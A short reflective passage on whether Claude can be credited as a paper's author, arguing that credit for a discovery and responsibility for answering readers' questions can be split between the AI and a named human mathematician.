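A company that signs a paper can still correct or withdraw it after the staff who worked on it have left. But readers then have no particular person to question. The ICMJE accepts papers under a group's name but requires the group to identify the members who take responsibility as authors.

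If Claude is a paper's author, readers can ask Claude about it, and might get a better explanation than any person could give. But a new instance would have to work from the paper and any notes, and another company's model could do the same, so being able to explain a proof doesn't make something its author. If the explanation revealed a mistake in a definition, someone at Anthropic would have to decide whether to correct the paper.

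Much of this dispute comes from treating credit and the duty to answer as one thing. Crediting a mathematician with an idea she didn't have would be misleading, but she can answer for a proof she didn't discover, as people do when they edit a dead colleague's notes for publication. A paper could credit Claude with finding a proof and also name a mathematician who has understood it and agreed to answer readers' questions.
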